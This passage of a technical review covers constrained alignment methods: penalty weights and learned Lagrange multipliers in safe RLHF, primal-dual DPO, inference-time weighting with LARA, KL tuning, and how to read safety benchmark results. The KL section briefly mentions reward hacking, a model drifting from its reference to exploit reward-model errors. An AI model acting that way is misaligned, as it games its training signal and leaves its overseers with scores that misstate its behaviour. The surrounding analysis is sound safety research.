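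They trace the errors to the original model's training, which combines comparisons with absolute labels. The number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of responses. Five responses, for example, have five labels but ten pairs. In their toy example, ten comparisons rank one safe response as more harmful than an even safer one that scores −0.9. These comparisons outweigh the five labels and push the first response's score to about 0.1, just inside the unsafe range. CS-RLHF's cost model learns only from labels of safe or unsafe. This suits a limit better, because a limit needs a meaningful zero point, which a ranking doesn't provide.

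### Learned multipliers with guarantees

Researchers who keep the multiplier have tried to remove its instability and its cost instead. Much of this work starts from a formula for the best policy. If a model could take any form at all, the one that maximises $r - \lambda c$ with a KL penalty would be

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

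where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reference model's probabilities stay in place, except that responses with a high net score gain and the others lose. There is only one best policy at each weight, so the KL penalty breaks ties just as the entropy bonus did in the choice between actions A and B.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula, without the cost term, to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving for $r$ shows that the difference in reward between two responses depends only on their probabilities under the trained and reference models, because $Z(x)$ cancels. Engineers can therefore fit the language model directly to people's comparisons of responses.

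With a constraint this breaks down, because annotators compare responses by helpfulness or by harmfulness, never by $r - \lambda c$. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, get around the problem by solving for the cost. For two responses to the same prompt, writing $\Delta$ for the difference between them,

$$\Delta c = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\Delta r - \beta\,\Delta \log\frac{\pi_\lambda}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right).$$

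They first train one model with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons and use its probabilities to compute $\Delta r$. They then fit a second model to the harmfulness comparisons at the current $\lambda$, adjust $\lambda$ and repeat. This requires two trained models, whereas Safe RLHF needs three (a reward model, a cost model and the language model), so it uses less memory. It may not save time, because each round fits a model at a new weight. Ten rounds could take about as long as a ten-point sweep unless each round starts from the previous result.

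Du and colleagues prove bounds on how much reward the resulting model loses and how far it exceeds the limit. The bounds depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible responses, but a variant that collects new comparisons during training removes that dependence. They contrast their method with SACPO, an earlier DPO-based method that needs the right multiplier in advance and whose error bound can be arbitrarily large if the designer picks the wrong one. In their experiments, their method beat SACPO and roughly matched a variant called P-SACPO. Human judges in the CS-RLHF study rated CS-RLHF almost level with P-SACPO on harmlessness, with 127 wins, 97 losses and 948 ties. The two studies ran different experiments, but their results give no sign of a large gap in safety between the best fixed and learned weights.

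Li and colleagues address stability with an optimistic method whose final policy converges at least to the neighbourhood of the best one. They use a small example to show how sensitive the weight can be. A model has two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it exactly 30% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.05.

The right multiplier is 1, where the two responses have equal net scores and the reference model is the best policy. The formula above gives the first response a probability of 76% at a multiplier of 0.9 and 5.5% at 1.1. A 10% error in the weight therefore leads to either serious under-enforcement or a model that hardly ever gives the better answer.

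With a step size of 0.6, optimistic updates converged on this problem but ordinary updates did not. Ordinary updates would probably have converged with a smaller step size. If the policy and the multiplier both update from the previous step's values, a linear approximation near the solution is stable when the multiplier's step size is below $\beta$ divided by the variance of the cost. Here that limit is $0.05/0.21$, or about 0.24.

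The same reservation applies to their test on Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They used Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models and deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. This is good evidence that the optimistic version tolerates a badly chosen step size, but the test doesn't show whether it beats an ordinary multiplier with a well-chosen step size.

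Their implementation is also simpler than their theory. Only the multiplier's update is optimistic, and it steps along $g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})$, where $g_t$ is the current gradient. This is the PI rule applied to $\ln\lambda$ with equal proportional and integral gains. An engineer who already runs a damped multiplier has most of the benefit and can set the two gains separately.

The convergence theorem also requires the reference model to give every response at least some minimum probability. Language models do, but the minimum can be tiny. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The size of the neighbourhood depends partly on this minimum, so the guarantee may be very loose for long responses.

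### Setting the weight after training

A designer can also apply the penalty when the language model answers, instead of during training. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. If the score is $r - \lambda c$, the designer can change the weight $\lambda$ without retraining.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show how to find that weight. Their method, LARA, works as follows:

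1. Draw several responses from the reference model for each of a small set of prompts, and score them for reward and cost.
2. For a trial value of $\lambda$, weight each response by $\exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$ relative to the others for its prompt. The weighted average cost estimates what the best policy at that $\lambda$ would cost.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if this estimate is above the limit, lower it if it is below, and repeat by bisection.

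The search reuses the same responses for every trial value of the penalty weight, so a bisection that would take days of training runs needs only a few passes over a table of scores. Increasing the weight can't raise the estimated cost, so a bad training batch can't make the search move the weight in the wrong direction, as it can in an ordinary sweep.

For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave a weight of 0.6. Smaller weights broke the limit in best-of-N sampling, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness. The 0.6 and CS-RLHF's 20 aren't comparable, since one multiplies an unbounded score and the other a probability. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall, and LARA had the best among methods that leave the model unchanged. The comparison did not include CS-RLHF.

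When Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the responses instead, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores barely changed with $\lambda$. They attribute this to the judge, which seems to have rated general quality in both cases, since its two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the evidence for the calibrated weight's benefit comes from evaluators closely related to the models LARA optimises.

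Their guarantee for the estimated weight is weak. Even with $\beta = 1$, rewards and costs no larger than 1, and a search up to $\lambda = 2$, it would take nearly seven billion responses per prompt to bring one term of the error bound down to 1. The measured curves are much better evidence that the calibration works.

The calibration prompts may not resemble the ones users send. To address this, Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the prompts many times, recalculating the weight each time, and using a value near the top of the resulting range. They offer this as a rule of thumb, without proof.

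### An average over prompts

Safe RLHF, CS-RLHF, primal-dual DPO and LARA all limit the average cost over prompts and responses. Du and colleagues first require every response to be within the limit, then relax this requirement because the resulting problem is hard to solve with neural networks. Pandit and colleagues say that enforcing safety on each sample would make training brittle and dominated by the worst violation.

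The relaxation matters more for a chatbot's safety than for a robot's energy use. With unbounded scores, very mild responses can offset a harmful one. If 99 responses score −1 and one scores 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. Probabilities can't be negative, so they prevent this kind of offsetting, but a limit of 0.5 on the average would still allow half of all responses to be certainly unsafe.

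Rare prompts are harder to handle. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for help with a weapon. A model that complies every time adds at most 0.001 to the average probability of harm, which has little effect on the multiplier. Attackers also don't draw their prompts from the training distribution, and they can send a prompt that works as often as they like.

A stricter limit on the same average helps only a little, because the model can meet it by becoming more cautious on ordinary prompts. Designers can instead set a separate limit for each category of dangerous request, so that ordinary prompts can't lower the average. Chittepu and colleagues also point to methods that constrain the whole distribution of costs, or that require the limit to hold with high confidence.

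Best-of-N sampling can apply the penalty to each response individually. Pandit and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 80 prompts, subtracted $K$ times any cost above the limit from each response's reward, and chose the response with the highest result. The chosen response was safe for 76 prompts with CS-RLHF's models and 49 with Safe RLHF's. But the method's guarantee holds only if at least one of the ten responses is safe and the cost model scores it as safe. These conditions are least likely to hold on the prompts where the penalty matters most.

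### The KL coefficient

The coefficient $\beta$ is a second penalty weight and poses the same tuning problem as $\lambda$. If $\beta$ is too high, the model hardly learns, and if it is too low, the model drifts far from the reference model and learns to exploit errors in the reward model, a failure called reward hacking.

If we drop the safety limit, Li and colleagues' two responses show the trade-off. The reference model gives the better response 30% of the time.

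| $\beta$ | Probability of the better response | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 1.20 |

A designer who wants to keep the divergence below 0.3 needs a $\beta$ somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and would have to search for the value. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would require multiplying $\beta$ by 10.

The designer can again remedy this by setting a target for the divergence and letting training adjust $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ by a percentage works better than adding a fixed amount, because the right value may lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. The designer then has to choose the target instead of $\beta$. The target is less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, but it is harder to interpret than a limit on unsafe responses, because nobody can say in advance how much divergence is too much.

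A target for one round of training also does not limit the total drift. In the pipeline that Pandit and colleagues follow, the first round uses the fine-tuned model as its reference and each later round uses the previous round's result, so every round can drift by the full target amount again.

The two weights also interact. In the formula for the best policy, the cost's influence depends on $\lambda/\beta$, and Chittepu and colleagues show that raising $\lambda$ by one unit lowers the expected cost by the variance of the cost divided by $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore makes the cost about twice as sensitive to the multiplier and halves the largest stable step size for the multiplier. In the example with the 30% limit, raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5 would shrink the effect of a 10% error in $\lambda$ from a range of 5.5–76% to one of 26–34%. An engineer who lowers $\beta$ to get more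 reward should expect to retune the multiplier.

Training methods that score several responses to the same prompt against one another change both weights again. Girgis and colleagues found that the result depends on whether the engineer standardises the reward and the cost before or after combining them. If the KL penalty stays outside the standardised score, dividing the score by the group's standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that standard deviation. With $\beta = 0.05$, the effective coefficient is 0.005 on a prompt where the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.1 where the standard deviation is 2.

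Standardising the cost separately has a similar effect on $\lambda$. Suppose the cost is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and the model gives eight responses to a prompt. If one is unsafe, its standardised cost is about 2.6; if four are unsafe, each has a standardised cost of 1. If all eight are unsafe, every response's cost equals the group's average, so the cost provides no training signal, whatever the value of $\lambda$. An engineer can detect this by logging how often whole groups are unsafe, and can restore the signal by adding a safe response to the group or by comparing costs with the limit instead of the group's average.

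## Judging whether the weight is right

However the weight is set, the practitioner has to judge from the logged returns and costs whether the run worked. The final averages are the place to start, but they don't show how often the policy exceeded the cost limit during training or how much the results of another run might differ.

### What to measure

Here is an invented run of ten epochs with a cost limit of 25. An epoch is one batch of experience plus the policy updates that use it.

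| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 40 | 35 | 28 | 24 | 22 | 27 | 31 | 24 | 23 | 25 |
| Return | 8 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 21 | 18 | 19 | 20 |

Final return and final cost are averages over the last part of training. Here, the last two epochs give a return of 19.5 and a cost of 24. A practitioner needs these figures from several seeds. If two more runs ended at costs of 20 and 31, the average cost would be 25, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The average would meet the limit even though one of the three runs exceeded it.

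The summed violation adds up every excess over the limit. Epochs below the limit count as zero, so they can't offset the excesses. Here the sum is 15 + 10 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 36. Stooke and colleagues used this measure to compare controllers. It grows with the length of the run and depends on the units of cost, so it can rank settings on one task but can't compare different tasks.

*CSPO* proposes three more measures. Violation frequency is the share of epochs above the limit, leaving out the first 30% of training. In the invented run, two of the seven epochs from 4 to 10 are over the limit, or 29%. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation to the first epoch back within the limit. One violation starts in epoch 6 and the agent is back within the limit in epoch 8, so the time to safety is 2. Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before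 it. The return falls from 20 in epoch 6 to 18 in epoch 8, so the agent preserves 90%.

Each of these metrics can mislead on its own. Violation frequency counts an excess of 0.1 the same as an excess of 50. A violation that lasts until the end of training has no time-to-safety value, so the worst runs can drop out of that average. Reward preservation compares an agent only with itself. In *CSPO*'s experiments on PointGoal, the agent with a PID-controlled multiplier preserved 99% of its return during recoveries, but its final return was about a quarter of the CSPO agent's. The ratio also means little when returns are close to zero.

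An epoch in those experiments has 20,000 steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a time to safety of three epochs means about 60 episodes under policies that exceed the limit, which matters a great deal on a real robot.

### Reading the curves

It helps to plot return, cost and the multiplier against the same time axis, because averages can't show why a run failed. Stooke and colleagues plot $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the share of the update that goes to cost. This share stays between 0 and 1, which makes large swings in the multiplier easy to see.

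| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost flat above the limit | The fixed weight is too low, or the multiplier is rising too slowly | Raise the fixed weight, or the multiplier's step size or starting value |
| Cost far below the limit | The weight is too high, or the multiplier hasn't come down from an early peak | Lower the weight or the starting value, or keep large violations out of the running sum |
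| Regular swings in cost, with the multiplier peaking a quarter of a cycle later | The multiplier lags behind the policy | Add a proportional term or a squared penalty |
| Multiplier at its cap | The cap is too low, or training can't reach the limit | Train an agent on cost alone, then raise the cap if that agent meets the limit |
| Steady cost, wildly moving multiplier, low return | The multiplier's step size is too large | Reduce the step size and add a proportional term |

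These are first guesses, and two of them need checking before the practitioner acts. If the cost has leveled off above the limit but a learned multiplier is still rising, the run may be too short.

A cost far below the limit isn't always a fault. On the Circle task, with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues' fixed-weight agents had an average cost of 4.8 and a return of 45.2. Agents with an ordinary learned multiplier had a higher cost of 19.9 but a return of only 41.8. Training once more with a lower weight shows whether accepting a higher cost would raise the return.

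### Three ways of setting the weight, at two limits

Spoor and colleagues compared a fixed weight, the ordinary gradient update and a PID-controlled multiplier on eight tasks, with two limits per task and ten seeds per setting. They set each fixed weight to the value in their sweep where the cost curve crosses the limit. The table shows return, then cost, for the four navigation tasks.

| Task and limit | Fixed | Gradient | PID |
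|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4, 3.9 | 42.4, 9.6 | 41.3, 4.1 |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| Button, 10 | 0.3, 11.4 | 0.5, 7.8 | 3.8, 15.6 |
| Button, 25 | 3.8, 14.1 | 5.6, 26.7 | 5.4, 24.9 |
| Push, 10 | 0.9, 11.9 | 0.6, 8.9 | 2.0, 10.7 |
| Push, 25 | 5.0, 28.1 | 4.4, 25.4 | 5.5, 20.4 |

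No method was consistently best. Across the sixteen combinations of task and limit, the gradient update had the highest return within the limit in seven, PID in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining one, Goal with a limit of 25, all three averages exceeded the limit.

The ranking often changed with the limit. At a limit of 10, the gradient update was best on three of the four navigation tasks, and PID broke the limit on those three. At 25, PID was best on three of the four. A researcher who tested only one limit could have reported either method as the clear winner, depending on the limit.

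The gradient update kept its average cost within the limit in twelve of the sixteen combinations, compared with nine for each of the others. Some of its failures were tiny, such as an average cost of 25.35 in Push with a limit of 25, but they count as violations just like PID's 27.5 at a limit of 10.

The fixed weights did worse than one might expect from a sweep of 25 values. In Circle, the weight that should have given a cost of 25 gave 4.8. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to smoothing of the curves. Where cost falls steeply with the weight, a smoothed curve can pass through a cost of 25 even if few runs end there, because it averages runs far above the limit with runs far below it. The results in the fixed column therefore partly reflect how accurately a weight can be read off a smoothed curve.

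Reading the weight off the curve failed badly on the Ant speed-limit task. At a limit of 25, the fixed weight gave an average return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, while both learned multipliers gave returns above 3,300.

### Twelve methods at one limit

*CSPO* compares its method, which scales the penalty by how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters, with eleven others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The tests use a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The results are interquartile means (the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters) over the last 100 epochs. Here are return and cost for three of the twelve methods.

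| Task | CSPO | Ordinary multiplier | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8, 23.7 | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 |
| PointButton | 10.2, 24.4 | 9.1, 24.1 | 1.4, 24.0 |
| CarGoal | 27.1, 24.0 | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 |
| CarButton | 0.7, 23.4 | 0.5, 25.8 | −1.4, 32.7 |
| Ant | 3,232, 24.5 | 3,134, 24.3 | 3,190, 25.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,497, 18.0 | 6,415, 25.5 | 6,417, 26.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008, 15.5 | 1,841, 24.6 | 2,798, 24.2 |
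| Hopper | 1,692, 7.1 | 607, 22.6 | 1,579, 21.4 |
| Swimmer | 91, 4.8 | 64, 30.5 | 67, 24.7 |

The best evidence for CSPO is that it had the highest return within the limit on all four navigation tasks. It was also the only one of the three methods in the table that kept its cost under 25 on every task.

HalfCheetah is the clearest case against CSPO. PID earned 39% more than CSPO there while staying within the limit, and FOCOPS, another first-order method, earned slightly more than PID. Some of CSPO's leads are also too small to be sure of. On Swimmer, its 95% confidence interval is 91 ± 56. On CarGoal, the ordinary multiplier earned more than CSPO but fails because its cost exceeded the limit by 1.8, which is less than the ±2.0 margin of error on that cost.

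CSPO also benefited somewhat from tuning, because it used one correction strength for navigation and another for speed limits, while the penalty methods used a single factor for all nine tasks. *CSPO* argues that its lead over the ordinary multiplier and over APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method, isolates the benefit of scaling by sensitivity. But APPO also differs in the strength of its penalty, so a cleaner test would switch off only the scaling.

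The recovery results are similar. CSPO had the shortest time to safety of six methods on all four navigation tasks. On PointGoal it took 3.1 epochs, compared with 7.1 for the ordinary multiplier and 6.5 for PID. APPO recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, taking 3.2 epochs on HalfCheetah compared with CSPO's 8.2.

Fast recovery doesn't necessarily mean few violations. On PointButton, CSPO recovered faster than the ordinary multiplier (3.7 epochs versus 5.1) but had more violations (104 versus 83). A designer who cares about total exposure to unsafe behaviour should look at the summed violation too.

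*CSPO* attributes the slower recoveries to the method's gentler corrections where the cost is very sensitive to the policy's parameters. On HalfCheetah, recovery took 7.5 epochs in the most sensitive 30% of violating states and 4.2 in the least sensitive. The gentler corrections are supposed to protect the return, but reward preservation was slightly lower in the sensitive group on all three tasks tested (1.00 compared with 1.04 on HalfCheetah). It might have been even lower without the gentler corrections, so these figures are better evidence for why recovery is slower than for any benefit to the return.

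### Why PID looks worse than in its original paper

Stooke and colleagues found that adding a proportional term lowered the summed violation on every task they studied, including PointGoal1 and CarButton1. Later results on similar tasks look very different. Besides the low returns in *CSPO*, Ji and colleagues report that on CarGoal1 a PID-controlled agent earned 3% of an unconstrained agent's return, and its cost was 2.5 times the limit. With the ordinary multiplier, the agent earned 43%, and its cost was 0.4 times the limit.

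Ji and colleagues nevertheless conclude that PID control works, writing that its returns during training closely resemble those of the ordinary multiplier and that the agent spends less time far above the limit. They base this on a chart that pools 46 tasks, so failures on a few of them would be hard to see. On the speed-limit tasks, however, PID earned more than the ordinary multiplier on four of the six in their results and on all five in the *CSPO* table above, so the problem seems to lie mostly with navigation.

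The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. The same agent can have both lower summed violations and a lower final return. Stooke and colleagues' clearest evidence on return comes from the four-legged Doggo robot, which neither *CSPO* nor Spoor and colleagues tested.

The gains also differ. Spoor and colleagues set the proportional and integral gains to 0.0001 each and the derivative gain to zero. In the original experiment closest to theirs, on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25 and the same rescaling of gradients, Stooke and colleagues used a proportional gain of 0.1 and an integral gain of 0.001. They also divided costs by 10, which makes the absolute values hard to compare. But the ratio of proportional to integral gain, which doesn't depend on the units of cost, was 100 to 1 in the original and 1 to 1 in the later study. At 1 to 1, the proportional term adds no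 more to the multiplier than one extra update of the running sum would, so it provides hardly any damping.

Spoor and colleagues therefore tested something close to an ordinary multiplier with a very small step size. That would explain the result in Goal with a limit of 10. The multiplier started at 1, and the right weight, according to the sweep, was 4.67. With an integral gain of 0.0001, raising the multiplier that far takes a total of 36,700 units of violation, or an average of 21 in each of the run's 1,750 epochs. The final violation was about 17, so the multiplier was probably too low for most of the run. The gradient update, as they write it, has a step size of 0.035 and needs only 105 units for the same increase.

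It would also explain why PID did well in Circle, where the right weights were 0.80 and 1.07, since a multiplier that starts at 1 and barely moves stays close to both. Spoor and colleagues say their setting is the most common in practice and list the lack of other settings as a limitation.

Slow gains can't explain the results in *CSPO*, though. On PointGoal with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues' PID agents had a return of 24.7 and a cost of 30.8, while those in *CSPO* had a return of 6.4 and a cost of 25.1. A weight that was simply too high would have pushed the cost well below the limit, but the cost in *CSPO* was almost exactly at the limit. A multiplier that jumps between extremes would fit better, since Stooke and colleagues saw a steady cost and a reduced return when they made the integral gain too large. But *CSPO* doesn't list its PID gains, so this is a guess.

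The training loops differed too. Stooke and colleagues took eight gradient steps on each batch, while the settings in both later studies allow about 390. Proportional control matches an augmented Lagrangian only when the policy takes one step per multiplier update, so it may damp less well in a loop that takes hundreds. Stooke and colleagues also used a policy with memory. Ji and colleagues adjusted the Point and Car robots for Safety-Gymnasium to stop them from oscillating excessively, so tasks with the same name differ slightly.

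The published results can't confirm any of these explanations, because the studies changed many settings at once. A useful experiment would run the original gains on the current PointGoal1 task, first with eight gradient steps per batch and then with several hundred. Until someone does that, a poor benchmark result for PID is weak evidence against the method unless the researchers tuned its gains.

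### When the average meets the limit

A designer deploys only one policy, so the costs of individual runs matter as well as the average over ten. In the Button task with a limit of 25, PID counts as the best method because its average cost was 24.85, but the standard deviation across seeds was 8.39. If the costs were normally distributed, about half the runs exceeded the limit.

For the gradient update in Circle, with an average of 19.9 and a standard deviation of 7.7, the same calculation gives about one run in four exceeding 25. With the same spread, the average would have to be about 12 for only one run in twenty to exceed 25. Spoor and colleagues note that a method with a good average can still produce runs that violate the constraint, and that a method with a worse average sometimes satisfies it.

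The spread depends on both the task and the limit. Ji and colleagues, who used a limit of 25, found that algorithms differed more on navigation tasks, whose layouts are random, than on speed-limit tasks. In Walker2d, the costs of fixed-weight runs had a standard deviation of only 3.8 at that limit. At a limit of 400, the standard deviation was 319 and the average cost was 410, so hardly any of those runs can have ended near the limit.

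Papers also use the ± sign to report spread in different ways. In Spoor and colleagues, it gives the standard deviation, which measures how much individual runs vary. In *CSPO*, it gives a 95% confidence interval for the average, which shrinks as the number of seeds grows. Circle's 7.7 would become about 4.8 if reported as a confidence interval, although the runs would vary just as much.

An interquartile mean hides bad runs even more effectively. If five runs end at costs of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 80, their ordinary average is 34, but dropping the lowest and highest runs brings it down to 24 and the method passes. Dropping extremes makes sense when comparing typical returns, because one lucky run shouldn't decide the ranking. For safety, the run at 80 may be the most important result, so the worst run and the share of runs over the limit are worth reporting alongside any average.

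### From training to deployment

Even if a single run meets the cost limit during training, the policy it saves may exceed that limit afterwards. The final cost in a paper is an average over many successive policies. *CSPO*, for example, averages over 100 epochs. If the cost is still oscillating when training ends, the saved policy's cost may be far from that average.

The deployed policy may also choose its actions differently than it did during training, when it sampled them at random. Engineers often remove this randomness afterwards by always taking the most likely action. In the choice between actions A and B, the best permitted policy is an even mix of the two, and this change would replace it with one that always takes the same action.

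The practitioner should freeze the policy, have it choose actions the way it will in deployment, and measure its cost on new episodes. Suppose the true cost is 20, the limit is 25, and individual episodes have a standard deviation of 40. With 100 episodes, the average has a standard error of 4, which is too large to rule out a cost above 25 with 95% confidence. Ruling it out would take about 175 episodes.

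A policy chosen as the best of several seeds needs a second test on new episodes. If ten policies all have a true cost of 27 and each measurement has a standard error of 4, the lowest of the ten measurements will be about 21 on average. The selected policy looks safe only because its test episodes had low costs by chance, and the second test will usually show this.

A weight that works in the simulator may still fail on the real system, because the two differ. Ji and colleagues caution that results from their simulated tasks may not transfer to complex, safety-critical applications, and leave the move to physical robots for future work.

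In most of these methods, the multiplier also stops adjusting when training ends. Suppose the agent in the running example has settled at $x = 1$, exactly at the limit, and the real system adds 0.2 to every cost. If this happened during training, the multiplier would rise from 4 to 4.4 and bring $x$ down to 0.8. After deployment, the policy stays at $x = 1$ with a cost of 1.2. The designer can keep the multiplier as an input to the policy and continue to adjust it, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do, or monitor the cost and retrain when it drifts. Both options require the deployed system to measure the cost.
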